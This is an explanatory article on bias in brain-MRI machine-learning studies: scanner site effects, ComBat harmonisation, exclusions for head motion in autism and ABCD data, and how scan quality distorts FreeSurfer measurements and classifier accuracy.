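ComBat estimates a shift and scale for each hospital from its scans, so it has neither for a hospital that was missing from the data used to fit it. Saqib and Horovitz acknowledge that their method therefore cannot handle an entirely new scanner. They also say each scanner needs at least about 20 scans, and their results fluctuated wildly when they included a scanner with only a few.

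A hospital could supply some scans first, but if they all come from patients, ComBat will treat part of the disease's effect as a property of the scanner. Sampaio, Tassi and colleagues (2025), in *A generalizable normative deep autoencoder for brain morphological anomaly detection*, avoided this by using only healthy people to estimate the site effects. Their model learned the normal range of brain measurements from 1,109 healthy adults in one American project, and they wanted to apply it to people with bipolar disorder at seven other sites. They used a version of ComBat that adjusts every site to match a chosen reference, here the American data. They estimated the shifts and scales from 363 healthy controls at the seven sites, then applied them to those controls and to 187 patients.

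This approach keeps diagnosis out of the adjustment, but it requires scans of healthy volunteers, which few hospitals collect. The adjustment also fits the controls used to estimate the site effects better than it fits anyone else, so patients can look slightly more unusual than they are. Using different controls for the comparison would remove this bias.

### When harmonisation removes the disease

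Leaving the diagnosis out of ComBat prevents the leak but removes some of the disease signal when site and diagnosis are correlated. Suppose one hospital scanned 90 patients and 10 controls, and another scanned 10 patients and 90 controls. The scanners are identical, and the disease shrinks a structure by 0.10 ml. The first hospital's average is 0.08 ml lower than the second's, purely because it has more patients. ComBat treats that gap as a scanner effect and removes it. The average difference between patients and controls then falls from 0.10 ml to 0.036 ml, a loss of almost two thirds.

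Belov and colleagues say they cannot rule out such overcorrection in their own results, but their cohort sizes suggest that it was modest. If depression had the same effect in every cohort, removing each cohort's average completely would still leave about 85% of the average difference between patients and controls, because most of the data came from cohorts that had scanned substantial numbers of both. The classifiers also did just as badly on unseen sites when the data had not been corrected with ComBat.

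The low accuracy therefore probably means that these 152 measurements contain very little information about whether an individual is depressed. It does not rule out a signal in other kinds of scan, or in image details that FreeSurfer's measurements leave out.

### Identifying the site from Parkinson's scans

Neural networks that use whole images can draw on many more site cues than classifiers that use measurements. In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023) trained networks to identify the site of a scan. They used 1,880 T1-weighted scans from 41 sites, covering 867 people with Parkinson's disease and 1,013 healthy people. They trained the networks on 80% of each site's scans and tested them on the rest.

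A network that used ordinary preprocessed scans identified the correct site 85% of the time. Accuracy was still 85% after histogram matching, which harmonises images by rescaling their brightness values so that the overall distribution matches that of a reference image. Histogram matching applies one rule to the whole image, so it cannot correct a bright patch near one part of a head coil or a distortion in one corner.

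The third version used deformation maps, which record how much software had to stretch or squeeze each part of a brain to fit a template. These maps contain no brightness information. Accuracy fell to 54%, still far better than guessing among 41 sites. As a check, the team randomly assigned the scans to ten artificial sites of equal size. Networks named the "site" correctly about 10% of the time, as expected by chance.

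The deformation maps may have shown real differences between the people at each site. Age contributed significantly to the network's results on the maps, and the network relied on areas that change with age, such as the fluid-filled ventricles. These areas are also difficult for software to align, so preprocessing errors could have contributed.

The overlap between site and diagnosis, which can let a disease classifier use differences between sites, also helped the networks use diagnosis to identify the site. The network that used ordinary scans identified the correct site for 93% of healthy people but only 75% of people with Parkinson's disease. With deformation maps, the figures were 74% and 32%. One of the largest contributors, a study called OASIS, supplied only healthy people, and the networks often assigned scans from other sites to it.

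### Does the Parkinson's classifier contain the site?

The 2023 networks were trained to identify the site, so their success did not show that a network trained to detect Parkinson's disease would also learn the site. Souza, Winder and colleagues (2024) tested this on the same 1,880 scans in *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*. They first trained a network to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people. It reached 74% accuracy in a mixed-site split, with 85% sensitivity and 64% specificity.

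Such a network converts an image into a list of features through a series of layers, and its last layer combines the features into a diagnosis. The team replaced the last layer with a new one and trained it to predict the site, the scanner model or the person's sex. They froze the other layers so that the features stayed the same. Since the new layer could only weigh and add up these features, any success had to come from information already in the Parkinson's network.

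| What the new layer predicted | Number of options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Site | 41 | 71% |
| Scanner model | 19 | 79% |
| Sex | 2 | 75% |

The result for sex is weaker than it looks, because men made up 65% of the test set and labelling everyone male would have been 65% accurate. The layer correctly identified 92% of men but only 45% of women, a balanced accuracy of about 68%. The results for site and scanner are more striking because there were so many possible sites and scanners.

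Image quality, which had been a shortcut in the Paris dementia data, may also have helped the network identify sites here. In a plot of the network's features, one small cluster was separate from the rest. Souza and colleagues suggest that poor image quality may explain it, because they found ring artefacts in scans from a study called BIOCOG. Excluding those scans might remove the cluster, but most of the site information would remain, because the new layer could identify about 20 of the 41 sites.

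### Why finding the site does not prove a shortcut

A network can contain information that it does not use for its diagnosis. Suppose one of its features tracks the scanner perfectly, but the original last layer gives that feature a weight of zero. The feature would have no effect on the diagnosis, but a new last layer trained to identify the scanner would give it a large weight and succeed. The frozen-layer test therefore shows that a site shortcut was possible, but not how much the diagnosis depended on it.

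In earlier work, Glocker and colleagues used brain scans from two British studies to tell women from men. The studies were easy to tell apart, but this did not inflate accuracy when each had equal numbers of women and men. With brain size preserved, accuracy was 83% on the pooled data, compared with 81% and 84% within the individual studies. When one study was 80% women and the other 80% men, the site became a useful clue to sex. Accuracy rose to 86% with brain size preserved, and from 80% to 85% in scans stretched to a common brain size.

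Souza and colleagues looked for evidence that the Parkinson's network had used the site. The frequency of Parkinson's disease differed significantly between sites and between scanners, but not between the sexes, so site and scanner could have helped with the diagnosis. The team then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the relationship between the true and predicted diagnosis passed through the site that the new layer had assigned. The effect through the site was as large as the direct effect (1.50 and 1.49). The effect through the scanner was smaller than the direct effect (0.73 and 2.00).

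These numbers are consistent with a shortcut, but they could also arise because the predicted diagnosis and the assigned site come from the same features. If a healthy man has unusual anatomy that resembles Parkinson's disease, the original layer may label him a patient, and the new layer may assign him to a site that scanned many patients. The two errors would then be related even if the network had never used a scanner cue.

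Testing the classifier on sites it wasn't trained on would give better evidence, since a classifier that depends on familiar sites should do worse on new ones. Researchers can also calculate balanced accuracy within each site, as they can within each quality grade. This requires enough people from both groups at each site, which many collections don't have.

The team's next study, *HarmonyTM* (Souza, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), trained a Parkinson's network so that its features would contain less information about the scanner. This is one of several image-based methods for making classifiers more robust. Accuracy in identifying the scanner fell from 53% to 30%, while accuracy in diagnosing Parkinson's disease rose from 72% to 76%. This suggests that the network did not need all of the scanner information for its diagnoses.

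But of the 83 centres in that dataset, 44 had scanned no patients and 9 had scanned no controls, so those 53 cannot be used to compare patients with controls at the same centre. According to the numbers listed for each centre, assigning everyone the more common diagnosis at their centre would be right about 77% of the time. The improved network did no better. It could still have learned a great deal about Parkinson's disease, but its overall accuracy cannot show that it did.

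### Depression on left-out sites in 2026

A more recent study had better results for depression on unseen sites, using a different kind of scan. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The researchers divided each brain into 116 regions and calculated how closely the signals from every pair of regions rose and fell together. A neural network then classified the pattern of connections.

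The main dataset contained 1,604 people from 17 Chinese sites. The team trained the network on 16 sites and tested it on the remaining one, with each site held out in turn. Accuracy averaged 73% and ranged from 63% to 88% across sites. The mean AUC was 0.72, so the accuracy does not simply reflect sites where one diagnosis was much more common.

The features do not appear to have leaked information from the test site. Each person's correlations come only from their own scan, and the map of 116 regions was fixed in advance. Zheng and colleagues state that they chose the network's settings using only training data.

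To harmonise the data, Zheng and colleagues fitted ComBat only to the 16 training sites and then applied it to the left-out site. This avoids leakage, but it also means that ComBat had no shift or scale for the left-out site. They do not explain which values they used instead.

The mean of the 17 accuracies was about 67% without ComBat and 73% with it. Accuracy was higher with ComBat at 13 sites, the same at two and lower at two. Some of the gain could be genuine, because harmonising the training sites may help a network learn the disease instead of the scanners. Until it is clear how the left-out site was handled, 67% is the safer estimate of the network's accuracy at a new hospital.

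Differences between patients and controls, such as in education, could account for part of even that figure. Patients averaged 12.0 years of education and controls 13.6. If years of education follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, classifying people by education alone would give a balanced accuracy of about 59%. Zheng and colleagues included education among the covariates whose effects ComBat preserves, so the network could still use any related differences in brain connections. Head movement is a less likely explanation, since patients and controls moved almost the same amount on average.

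The team also trained the network on the Chinese data and tested it on 446 people from four Japanese sites. Accuracy ranged from 66% to 74% and AUC from 0.62 to 0.72. ComBat again learned only from the Chinese sites, so the same question about the adjustment applies. The test was still demanding because the scanners, hospitals and population were all new. Zheng and colleagues regard the classifier as a research tool that is not yet accurate enough for clinical use.

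## Children excluded for moving in the scanner

Patients and controls moved almost equally in the depression study by Zheng and colleagues, but this is rarely the case in studies of autism. Functional MRI records a new image of the whole brain, called a frame, about every one to three seconds for several minutes. Researchers use these frames to measure functional connectivity, the correlation between signals from different regions. A small head movement changes the signal in many regions at once, which alters these correlations. Researchers therefore often exclude people who move too much, which tends to remove more autistic children than other children.

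Nebel, Lidstone and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for motion in resting-state fMRI*, examined how these exclusions change a study's sample. They pooled scans of 545 children aged 8 to 13 from the Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore. Of these, 173 were autistic children without an intellectual disability and 372 were typically developing. The study measured differences between groups and did not test a classifier, so it can show which children are excluded but not how excluding them changes a classifier's accuracy.

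### Two movement rules

The lenient rule removed frames in which the head had moved more than 3 mm or turned more than 3 degrees since the previous frame, then excluded any child with less than five minutes of continuous data left. The strict rule used framewise displacement, which combines shifts and rotations between one frame and the next into a single distance. It excluded children whose average displacement exceeded 0.2 mm, and those with less than five minutes of frames below 0.25 mm. The shortest scans lasted only 5 minutes 20 seconds, so a child with one of these scans could fail the strict rule by moving slightly in nine of the 128 frames.

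| | Autistic | Typically developing |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 173 | 372 |
| Complete records | 137 | 348 |
| Passed the lenient rule | 98 | 292 |
| Excluded by the lenient rule | 28.5% | 16.1% |
| Passed the strict rule | 26 | 139 |
| Excluded by the strict rule | 81.0% | 60.1% |

The percentages are shares of the 485 children with complete records, although the study's abstract gives them alongside the full total of 545. The study had already excluded 21% of the autistic children and 6% of the typically developing children because their records were incomplete. Of all the children enrolled, only 15% of the autistic children had both a complete record and a scan that passed the strict rule, compared with 37% of the typically developing children. Incomplete records and failed scans may be related, because Nebel and colleagues suspect that some children could not complete the tests of movement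 and intellectual ability.

Exclusion also lowered the share of autistic children, from 28% of those with complete records to 16% of those who passed the strict rule. A program that labelled every child typically developing would therefore have a plain accuracy of 84% instead of 72%.

### Which autistic children remained

The autistic children who passed the lenient rule tended to be older and to have higher intellectual ability than those who failed it. They had milder social difficulties, according to trained observers and questionnaires completed by parents and teachers. They also had better motor control, measured by how often unintended movements accompanied intended ones. Inattention and hyperactivity did not differ clearly between the two groups.

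These differences were small, with significant effects in the two diagnostic groups ranging from 0.08 to 0.27 on a scale where 0.1 is usually considered small and 0.3 medium. Nebel and colleagues used a looser standard of significance than usual. After correction for multiple tests, motor control had a p value of 0.01, but the other four traits had values between 0.05 and 0.08. The strict rule produced a similar pattern, but the evidence for it was weaker because only 26 autistic children were left.

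Even modest selection can distort a comparison if the same traits are related to connectivity, as they were among the children with usable scans. If a connection weakens as autistic traits become stronger, a sample of children with milder traits will make the difference between the groups look too small. Nebel and colleagues illustrated this with simulated data in which about 60% of autistic children and 88% of the others had usable scans. The true difference between the groups was half a standard deviation, but the estimate from the usable scans was smaller, and its confidence interval included zero.

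A classifier trained on the remaining children would also learn mostly from milder cases. Testing it on similar children could make it seem less or more accurate than it is. Children with stronger traits might be easier to recognise from their brains, but their scans might be harder to classify because they moved more.

Excluding people who move does not always shift a sample in the same direction. In *Autistic vs. Control Differences in MRI Scan Quality Across ABIDE-II Sites*, Pinheiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) applied common movement limits to 1,277 people in a collection of autism scans from many hospitals and universities. The limits again excluded a larger share of autistic people (30.9%) than of controls (18.5%). But the excluded autistic people had a slightly higher average IQ than those who remained (107.6 compared with 104.2). A correction that works for one collection may therefore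 be wrong for another.

### An autism classifier that improved after exclusion

In *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data*, Vidya, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on functional connectivity to distinguish autistic people from controls. Its accuracy was 91% before they excluded people with an average head displacement above 0.2 mm, and 98.2% afterwards, when 884 people from 17 sites remained.

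The researchers concluded that controlling movement is important for classification. However, they removed the high-movement scans from both the training and the test data, so the improvement could have come from a better classifier or an easier test. They could have checked by testing the original network on only the low-movement scans. If it had already scored 98% on those, then excluding the other scans made the test easier without improving the classifier.

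Neither figure is a good guide to performance at a new hospital, because Vidya and colleagues did not test the network on unseen sites. They also used the diagnoses to choose 1,000 of 6,670 connections for the network, and do not say whether they made this choice from the training data alone. If they used the test scans too, information about the test diagnoses leaked into the features. They note that earlier networks using all the connections reached at most 66.8%, so the choice of connections could matter a great deal.

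### Treating excluded scans as missing data

Nebel and colleagues proposed a way to correct for exclusion without using the poor scans. They treated each excluded child's connectivity as a missing measurement and used the child's other characteristics to account for it. They aimed to estimate the group difference they would have found if every child had kept still enough.

The method combines two models. The first estimates each child's probability of passing the movement rule from characteristics such as diagnosis, age, motor control and intellectual ability. The second, trained on children with usable scans, uses the same characteristics to predict connectivity for every child.

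Researchers can use the first model on its own to reweight the sample. Suppose a study has 50 mild and 50 severe cases of a disorder, and quality control keeps 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones. A classifier correctly identifies 70% of mild cases and 90% of severe cases. It gets 28 of the 40 remaining mild cases and 9 of the 10 remaining severe cases right, for an accuracy of 74%.

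Reweighting counts each remaining person as 1 divided by their probability of being kept, so each mild case counts as 1.25 people and each severe case as 5. The weighted number of correct answers is 28 × 1.25 + 9 × 5 = 80 out of 100, which restores the 80% accuracy the classifier would have had on the full group. Exclusion had made the classifier look worse by removing most of the severe cases, which were the easiest to recognise.

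The corrected figure is less precise than an ordinary result from 50 people. One extra error among the ten severe cases would lower it by five percentage points. The sample gives about as much precision as 32 equally weighted people, according to a standard formula that divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights.

A doubly robust estimate adds the second model. A simple version takes the average of the following quantity over everyone, including people with excluded scans:

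prediction + (kept ÷ probability of being kept) × (result − prediction)

Here "kept" is 1 for a remaining scan and 0 for an excluded one, and "result" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Everyone contributes a prediction, and people whose scans remain also contribute a correction, which is larger for the kinds of people whom quality control usually removes.

The table shows what happens in the example when one or both models are wrong. The wrong model of exclusion gives everyone a 50% chance of being kept, and the wrong model of the outcome predicts 74% accuracy for everyone.

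| Model of who is kept | Model of the outcome | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 80% |
| Right | Wrong | 80% |
| Wrong | Right | 80% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 74% |

Statisticians call the estimate doubly robust because it is correct if either model is right. Nebel and colleagues used a more elaborate method with the same property, doubly robust targeted minimum loss-based estimation. They fitted both models with a weighted combination of machine-learning methods to avoid assuming straight-line relationships.

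They applied the doubly robust method to the 98 autistic and 292 typically developing children who passed the lenient rule. An ordinary comparison found differences between the groups in 8 of 153 connections, and the doubly robust method found 25, including the same 8. They had set the expected share of false findings at 20%, so about five of the 25 may be false. With a stricter limit of 5%, the ordinary comparison found one difference and the doubly robust method found six.

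The correction changed each group's average connectivity only slightly. The additional findings could reflect a real gain in precision, or they could arise because the method can underestimate uncertainty in small samples. Nebel and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

For a classifier, reweighting assumes that the remaining and excluded scans of similar people are equally easy to classify. In the example, the ten remaining severe cases represent 40 excluded ones. If those 40 people moved in the scanner, their scans may be much harder to classify.

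If the classifier correctly identified only 24 of the 40 excluded severe cases and 5 of the 10 excluded mild ones, its accuracy on all 100 of the hospital's scans would be 66%. Reweighting would still give 80%, which is further off than the uncorrected 74%, because reweighting estimates how the classifier would perform if everyone had a good scan.

Brain researchers usually want the first kind of figure, to study connectivity without the effects of movement. A hospital needs the second kind unless it can obtain better scans. Evaluators can measure the second kind directly by running the classifier on the excluded scans. Reweighting is more useful when those scans no longer exist or when evaluators want to know how the classifier would perform after successful rescans.

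The method assumes that children with the same measured characteristics have the same average connectivity whether or not they pass the movement rule, and this is also uncertain in Nebel and colleagues' own use of it. Kami Koldewyn, a psychologist at Bangor University who was not involved in the study, questioned the assumption in The Transmitter's *Causal inference method mitigates motion bias in autism imaging studies*. Autistic children's brains vary widely, and researchers do not know whether the restless children who pass are typical of those who fail.

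The method also needs some children of every kind to pass. The highest score for autistic traits was 26 in the full sample but 23 among the children who passed the lenient rule, so any estimate for scores above 23 relied on extrapolation. The strict rule, which removed the most children, left too few autistic children to fit the outcome model, so the method could not be used with that rule.

### Who is excluded from a national study

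Peverill, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Data Quality and Bias*, asked the same question about the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which recruited 11,836 children aged 9 and 10 at 21 American sites. They compared eight ways of selecting functional MRI scans.

Two of the eight samples came from the ABCD study's official data release. One included every child whose scans had passed a visual check, and the other included only the children the study recommended for connectivity research. The other six samples came from the ABCD Community Collection, a separately processed version of the data. One of these had no movement limit. The other five required each child to have at least five minutes of frames with movement below a limit, which was 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1 mm depending on the sample.

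The table gives odds ratios for exclusion, not adjusted for other characteristics. An odds ratio above 1 means exclusion was more likely. If a rule excludes 20% of one group, an odds ratio of 2 means it excludes about 33% of the other. The last four rows compare children one standard deviation apart. Figures in brackets were not statistically significant.

| Characteristic | Official release, visual check | Official release, recommended | Community, no limit | Community, 0.2 mm | Community, 0.1 mm |
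|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of children excluded | 4% | 19% | 19% | 28% | 56% |
| Boys compared with girls | (1.11) | 1.52 | (0.96) | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Family income under $25,000 compared with $100,000–200,000 | 1.87 | 1.98 | 1.68 | 1.92 | 1.95 |
| Parents without a high-school diploma compared with college graduates | 1.59 | 1.65 | 2.59 | 2.52 | 2.21 |
| Black compared with White children | 1.69 | 1.79 | 1.85 | 1.89 | 2.11 |
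| Hispanic compared with White children | (1.08) | (1.13) | 1.71 | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Two or more traumatic events compared with none | (1.18) | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.27 | 1.32 |
| Higher cognitive test score | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| More general psychiatric symptoms | 1.14 | 1.20 | (1.04) | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Older age | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Higher body mass index | (1.04) | 1.22 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.25 |

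The limits of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 mm gave odds ratios between those for no limit and for 0.2 mm, or very close to them. The 56% for the strictest limit is the sum of the losses reported for each step. Peverill and colleagues give a maximum exclusion of 44.2% in their discussion, but that is roughly the share of children who remained.

Traits that are each modestly associated with exclusion can add up in the same child. The official recommendations excluded 39% of boys with very low cognitive scores, compared with 18.3% of the other children. Following them would therefore exclude a disproportionate number of the children whom a classifier for attention problems or learning difficulties is meant to help.

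Some of these differences had little to do with movement. Many appeared in the Community Collection before any movement limit was applied, when some sites had already lost up to 76% of their participants. Several of the sites with high losses had more children from racial and ethnic minorities. After Peverill and colleagues adjusted for site and the other characteristics, exclusion was no longer associated with race or neighbourhood, except for a higher exclusion rate among Asian children. Household income was not associated with exclusion in any of the eight selections once they adjusted for the other characteristics, even without adjusting for site.

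As the movement limit became stricter, the differences between the excluded children and the whole sample grew until the limit reached about 0.2 mm, then began to shrink. The researchers had expected the remaining sample to become steadily less representative. By 0.2 mm, most of the children at highest risk of failing had already been excluded, and the 0.1 mm limit removed many of the others. It excluded twice as many children as the 0.2 mm limit without further reducing the measured effects of movement.

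Peverill and colleagues found no limit on movement that both controlled it and left a representative sample. They recommend statistical methods for missing data, such as multiple imputation, which fills in each missing value several times to reflect the uncertainty. They warn that these methods cannot fully correct the bias if the missing brain signal helps determine who moves. An earlier study they cite gives some support for this possibility. Among 118 adults, connectivity differed between people who moved more and those who moved less, but not between high- and low-movement scans of the same person.

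### Why keeping every scan also misleads

The strongest argument for excluding children who move is that movement can look like the difference researchers are trying to find. It tends to strengthen correlations between nearby brain regions and weaken those between distant ones, which is the pattern one influential theory of autism predicts. If autistic children move more, a study that keeps every scan could appear to support the theory even if autistic and non-autistic children's brains were wired alike.

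Kay, Montez and colleagues (2025), in *Motion impact score for detecting spurious brain-behavior associations*, developed a test for this problem. They split each ABCD child's scan into a half with more movement and a half with less. A trait such as body weight does not change during a scan, so if its relationship with connectivity differs between the halves, movement is affecting the result.

Among 7,270 children, movement exaggerated the relationship between brain connectivity and 19 of 45 traits (42%), even after standard processing to reduce its effects. Removing frames with a displacement above 0.2 mm reduced the number of exaggerated relationships to one (2%). Movement also hid part of the relationship for 17 traits, and removing frames did not reduce that number. Stricter quality control can therefore prevent many false findings, but it may not recover the real effects that movement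 hides.

A classifier trained on every scan could learn to treat movement as a sign of autism. In Nebel and colleagues' data, labelling as autistic every child who failed the strict movement rule would give a balanced accuracy of about 60% without using any brain connectivity data. Excluding those children would remove this crude cue but would also change which autistic children the classifier learned to recognise.

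*Nonparametric Motion Control in Functional Connectivity Studies in Children* (Ran, Shultz and colleagues, 2024) presents MoCo, a method designed to keep children who moved in the analysis and remove the effect of their movement. MoCo models how connectivity depends on diagnosis, movement and other characteristics. It then estimates what the average connectivity of autistic and typically developing children would be if both groups moved only as much as the typically developing children who passed quality control. This works best if the same movement distorts both groups' scans equally, which is plausible because the distortion comes from the scanner.

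The team used scans of 132 autistic children and 245 other children. Only 34 of the autistic children and 126 of the others passed a strict movement rule. The team compared the connections between one brain region and 399 others. Keeping every scan without correcting for movement gave widespread differences between the groups, many of them in the long-distance connections that movement weakens. Excluding the children who failed the rule gave two differences, and MoCo gave four. Nebel and colleagues' method gave the fewest, possibly because it did not use the brain data from excluded children. In simulations, that method was also substantially biased when connectivity did not change linearly with movement.

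Another option is to exclude frames instead of children. *Increasing the representation of minoritized youth for inclusive and reproducible brain-behavior associations* (Ramduny, Uddin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in 5,733 ABCD children. Excluding children whose average displacement was above 0.2 mm kept 62% of White children, 53% of Hispanic children and 51% of Black children. Using only the 100 stillest frames from each child kept all but one child, and gave associations with cognitive scores similar to those from the full scans.

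One hundred frames are only 80 seconds of data, so each child's connectivity estimate is less precise. The approach might make it possible to classify nearly every child, but Ramduny and colleagues tested correlations, not diagnosis.

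## What happens when poor scans are kept

Keeping more children in a study helps only if their scans give usable measurements. The best evidence that many do not comes from *Addressing artifactual bias in large, automated MRI analyses of brain development* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025), by a team led by Joshua Roffman, a psychiatrist at Massachusetts General Hospital. The study examined FreeSurfer measurements from structural scans of children aged 9 and 10 in the ABCD study. It did not test a classifier, but many classifiers use measurements like these as input.

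### Ten thousand scans graded by hand

Mass General's *Artifactual Bias in Large MRI Analyses of Brain Development Is Pervasive* reports that the ABCD study's own quality check had passed all but 325 scans. Roffman's team graded 11,263 scans by how much manual correction FreeSurfer's outlines needed. Grade 1 meant about half an hour of corrections at most, grade 2 moderate correction, grade 3 substantial correction and grade 4 an unusable scan. The Transmitter's *Poor image quality introduces systematic bias into large neuroimaging datasets* reports that 55% of 10,295 scans were grade 2 or worse and 2% were unusable. These figures are not comparable with those from the Paris hospitals, where raters graded the visible faults in an image rather than the work needed to correct its outlines.

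In lower-quality scans, FreeSurfer underestimated the cortex's thickness and overestimated its surface area, and both errors grew as quality fell. *Effect of head motion-induced artefacts on the reliability* notes that head movement also affects grey matter estimates from SPM and FSL, two other widely used programs, so switching software would not necessarily avoid the problem.

The team then compared cortical volume in children with and without reported aggressive and rule-breaking behaviour.

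| Scans included | Regions with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Grade 1 only (about 4,600) | 3 |
| Grades 1 and 2 | 21 |
| All grades (about 10,300) | 43 |

Some of this increase could be real, because smaller differences become detectable in a larger sample. The team checked this using effect sizes, which should stay about the same as a sample grows. The effect size more than doubled in some regions as soon as grade 2 scans were added. It stayed stable in nine regions beyond the original three, which suggests that those differences were real and that the best scans alone were too few to detect them. That would leave the differences in roughly 30 of the 43 regions in doubt.

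The comparison between 3 and 43 regions also exaggerates the effect of scan quality, because the sample size and the statistical correction changed too. Mass General reports that the analysis of the best scans included a correction for quality and the analysis of all scans did not.

### Why a larger sample does not average out the error

Random errors push some measurements up and others down, so they tend to cancel in an average. Poor quality pushes cortical thickness mostly in one direction. If one group has more poor scans than the other, the result is a false difference:

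false difference = error in a poor scan × difference between the groups' shares of poor scans

Suppose, with invented numbers, that poor quality lowers measured thickness by 0.10 mm, and that 60% of children with behaviour problems and 50% of other children have poor scans. Even if the two groups' brains are identical, the first group's cortex will appear 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.01 mm thinner on average. This expected difference is the same in a sample of any size.

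A larger sample does shrink the uncertainty around the false difference. If thickness has a standard deviation of 0.15 mm, the standard error of the difference is 0.015 mm with 200 children in each group and 0.003 mm with 5,000. The false difference is less than one standard error in the small study, so researchers would usually attribute it to chance. In the large study it is more than three standard errors and easily passes a significance test.

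The same error can hide a real difference. If the cortex of children with behaviour problems were truly 0.01 mm thicker, the error would cancel the difference, and adding more children to the study would not reveal it. Roffman's team found both false positives and false negatives. If poor scans are equally common in both groups and distort them equally, the error cancels out of the comparison, though it still adds noise.

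Poor scans can also distort how the brain appears to develop. *Best Practices in Structural Neuroimaging of Neurodevelopmental Disorders* describes a study of people aged 5 to 22 in which cortical thickness seemed to follow a curve with age under standard quality control, but the curve was no longer detectable under stricter control. If the youngest children moved most, their cortex would have looked too thin, which could create such a curve. But stricter control also left fewer people, so the sample may have become too small to detect a real curve.

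### Counting holes in the cortex

Few teams can grade ten thousand scans by hand, so Roffman's group looked for an automatic measure of scan quality. The best was surface hole number, the count of holes in FreeSurfer's initial reconstruction of the cortex. FreeSurfer models the cortex of each half of the brain as a single folded sheet. The real sheet has no holes, so a hole in the reconstruction means the program mislabeled the tissue there. Blurred or noisy scans tend to produce more holes.

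Surface hole number identified lower-quality scans and wrongly flagged few good ones. Researchers can use it to exclude scans, or keep every scan and include the number as a covariate. The covariate removed only part of the bias, and hand grades worked better in the behavioural comparison. One likely reason is that an ordinary linear model assumes each extra hole adds the same amount of error, but two scans with the same number of holes can have errors in different places.

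The team recommends repeating an analysis at several quality thresholds. A difference that stays about the same size across thresholds is more credible than one that grows as more poor scans are included. A difference that shrinks under strict thresholds is harder to interpret. It may have been an artefact, or the strict thresholds may have removed the children with the most severe symptoms, who are more likely to fail quality checks.

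Correcting the outlines by hand avoids that ambiguity because every child stays in the study. The team did this for 150 grade 1 scans and 30 grade 2 scans. According to Mass General, the corrections significantly changed cortical thickness in 40 regions and volume in 28, and most of the changes were decreases. Thickness changed in the same direction in 18 of those 40 regions when the team corrected scans from a separate group of 292 young people. The corrections also strengthened the relationship between thickness and age.

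Even the best scans therefore contained errors that affect measurements. Correcting all 4,600 or so of these scans at half an hour each would take about 2,300 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The grades also cover a selected group, which leaves out some scans that a hospital has to deal with. *Genetic patterning for child psychopathology is distinct from that for adults*, which describes visual ratings of the same number of ABCD scans, reports that researchers had first set aside 451 scans flagged for a clinical consultation.

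### Poor and good samples of equal size

Hoffstaedter, Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of MRI Image Quality on Statistical and Predictive Analysis*, compared poor and good scans while holding the sample size constant. They used three public collections of scans from healthy adults aged 18 to 80: SALD from China, eNKI from the United States and CamCAN from Britain. Software combined measures of noise, uneven brightness and resolution into a grade for each scan, from 1 (excellent) to 6.

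The team drew low-quality, high-quality and random samples from these collections, balancing each sample for age and sex. They reduced every scan to 3,747 local grey matter volumes and removed the effect of head size. They then tested each volume for a difference between men and women, and separately trained a logistic regression classifier to predict a person's sex from all the volumes together.

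| Significant volumes, out of 3,747 | Low quality | Random | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 people | 14 | 108 | 219 |
| 1,094 people | 299 | 450 | 731 |

Using better scans revealed many more significant differences in brain volume, and so did including more people. The low-quality sample of 1,094 people showed more of these differences than the high-quality sample of 760. Sample size does not explain the whole gain over the smaller low-quality sample, however, because adding people also meant including better scans, which raised the average quality somewhat.

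Poor scans increased the number of significant differences in ABCD but reduced it in the study by Hoffstaedter and colleagues. The two results are compatible. Adding poor scans to ABCD enlarged the sample and could introduce false differences if children with behaviour problems had worse scans. Hoffstaedter and colleagues kept the sample size fixed and chose men and women by the same quality rule, so poor quality probably acted mainly as noise that hid real differences.

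The effect of scan quality on the classifier's performance varied between collections. In the smaller samples, its AUC in SALD was 0.64 on low-quality scans and 0.71 on high-quality ones. In eNKI it was about 0.77 and in CamCAN about 0.74, regardless of quality. In the three collections pooled, AUC rose modestly with quality, as in SALD.

The gain in SALD is weak evidence that scan quality affects a classifier's performance. Each SALD sample had only 200 people, which gives an AUC near 0.7 a standard error of about 0.04. A gap of 0.07 between two samples could therefore easily arise by chance. SALD also had the smallest quality difference between its low and high samples, at 0.31 of a grade, compared with 0.42 in eNKI and 0.44 in CamCAN. If quality had caused the gain, the other two collections should have shown it at least as clearly.

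### Why classifiers can lose less than group statistics

A group comparison tests each brain region separately, and a region counts as different only if its p value falls below a threshold. Hoffstaedter and colleagues ran 3,747 tests, so they required a p value below 0.05 ÷ 3,747, or about 0.000013. In a sample of 380 men and 380 women, the average difference between the sexes must be about 0.32 standard deviations to reach that level.

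Suppose the true difference between groups is 0.35 standard deviations in each of several brain regions, and noise in poor scans reduces it to 0.30. Each region's chance of passing the significance threshold falls from about 67% to 40%. On average, the number of significant regions therefore falls by about two-fifths, although the differences shrink by only a seventh.

A classifier does not need any single region to pass a threshold, because it adds up weak evidence from many. For k independent regions that each differ by d standard deviations, the best possible AUC is:

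AUC = Φ(d × √(k ÷ 2))

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above its average. With eight such regions, the AUC falls only from 0.76 to 0.73 when d falls from 0.35 to 0.30. Real regions are not independent and a trained classifier is not perfect, but the contrast remains. A classifier can also learn to give little weight to regions that poor scans measure badly.

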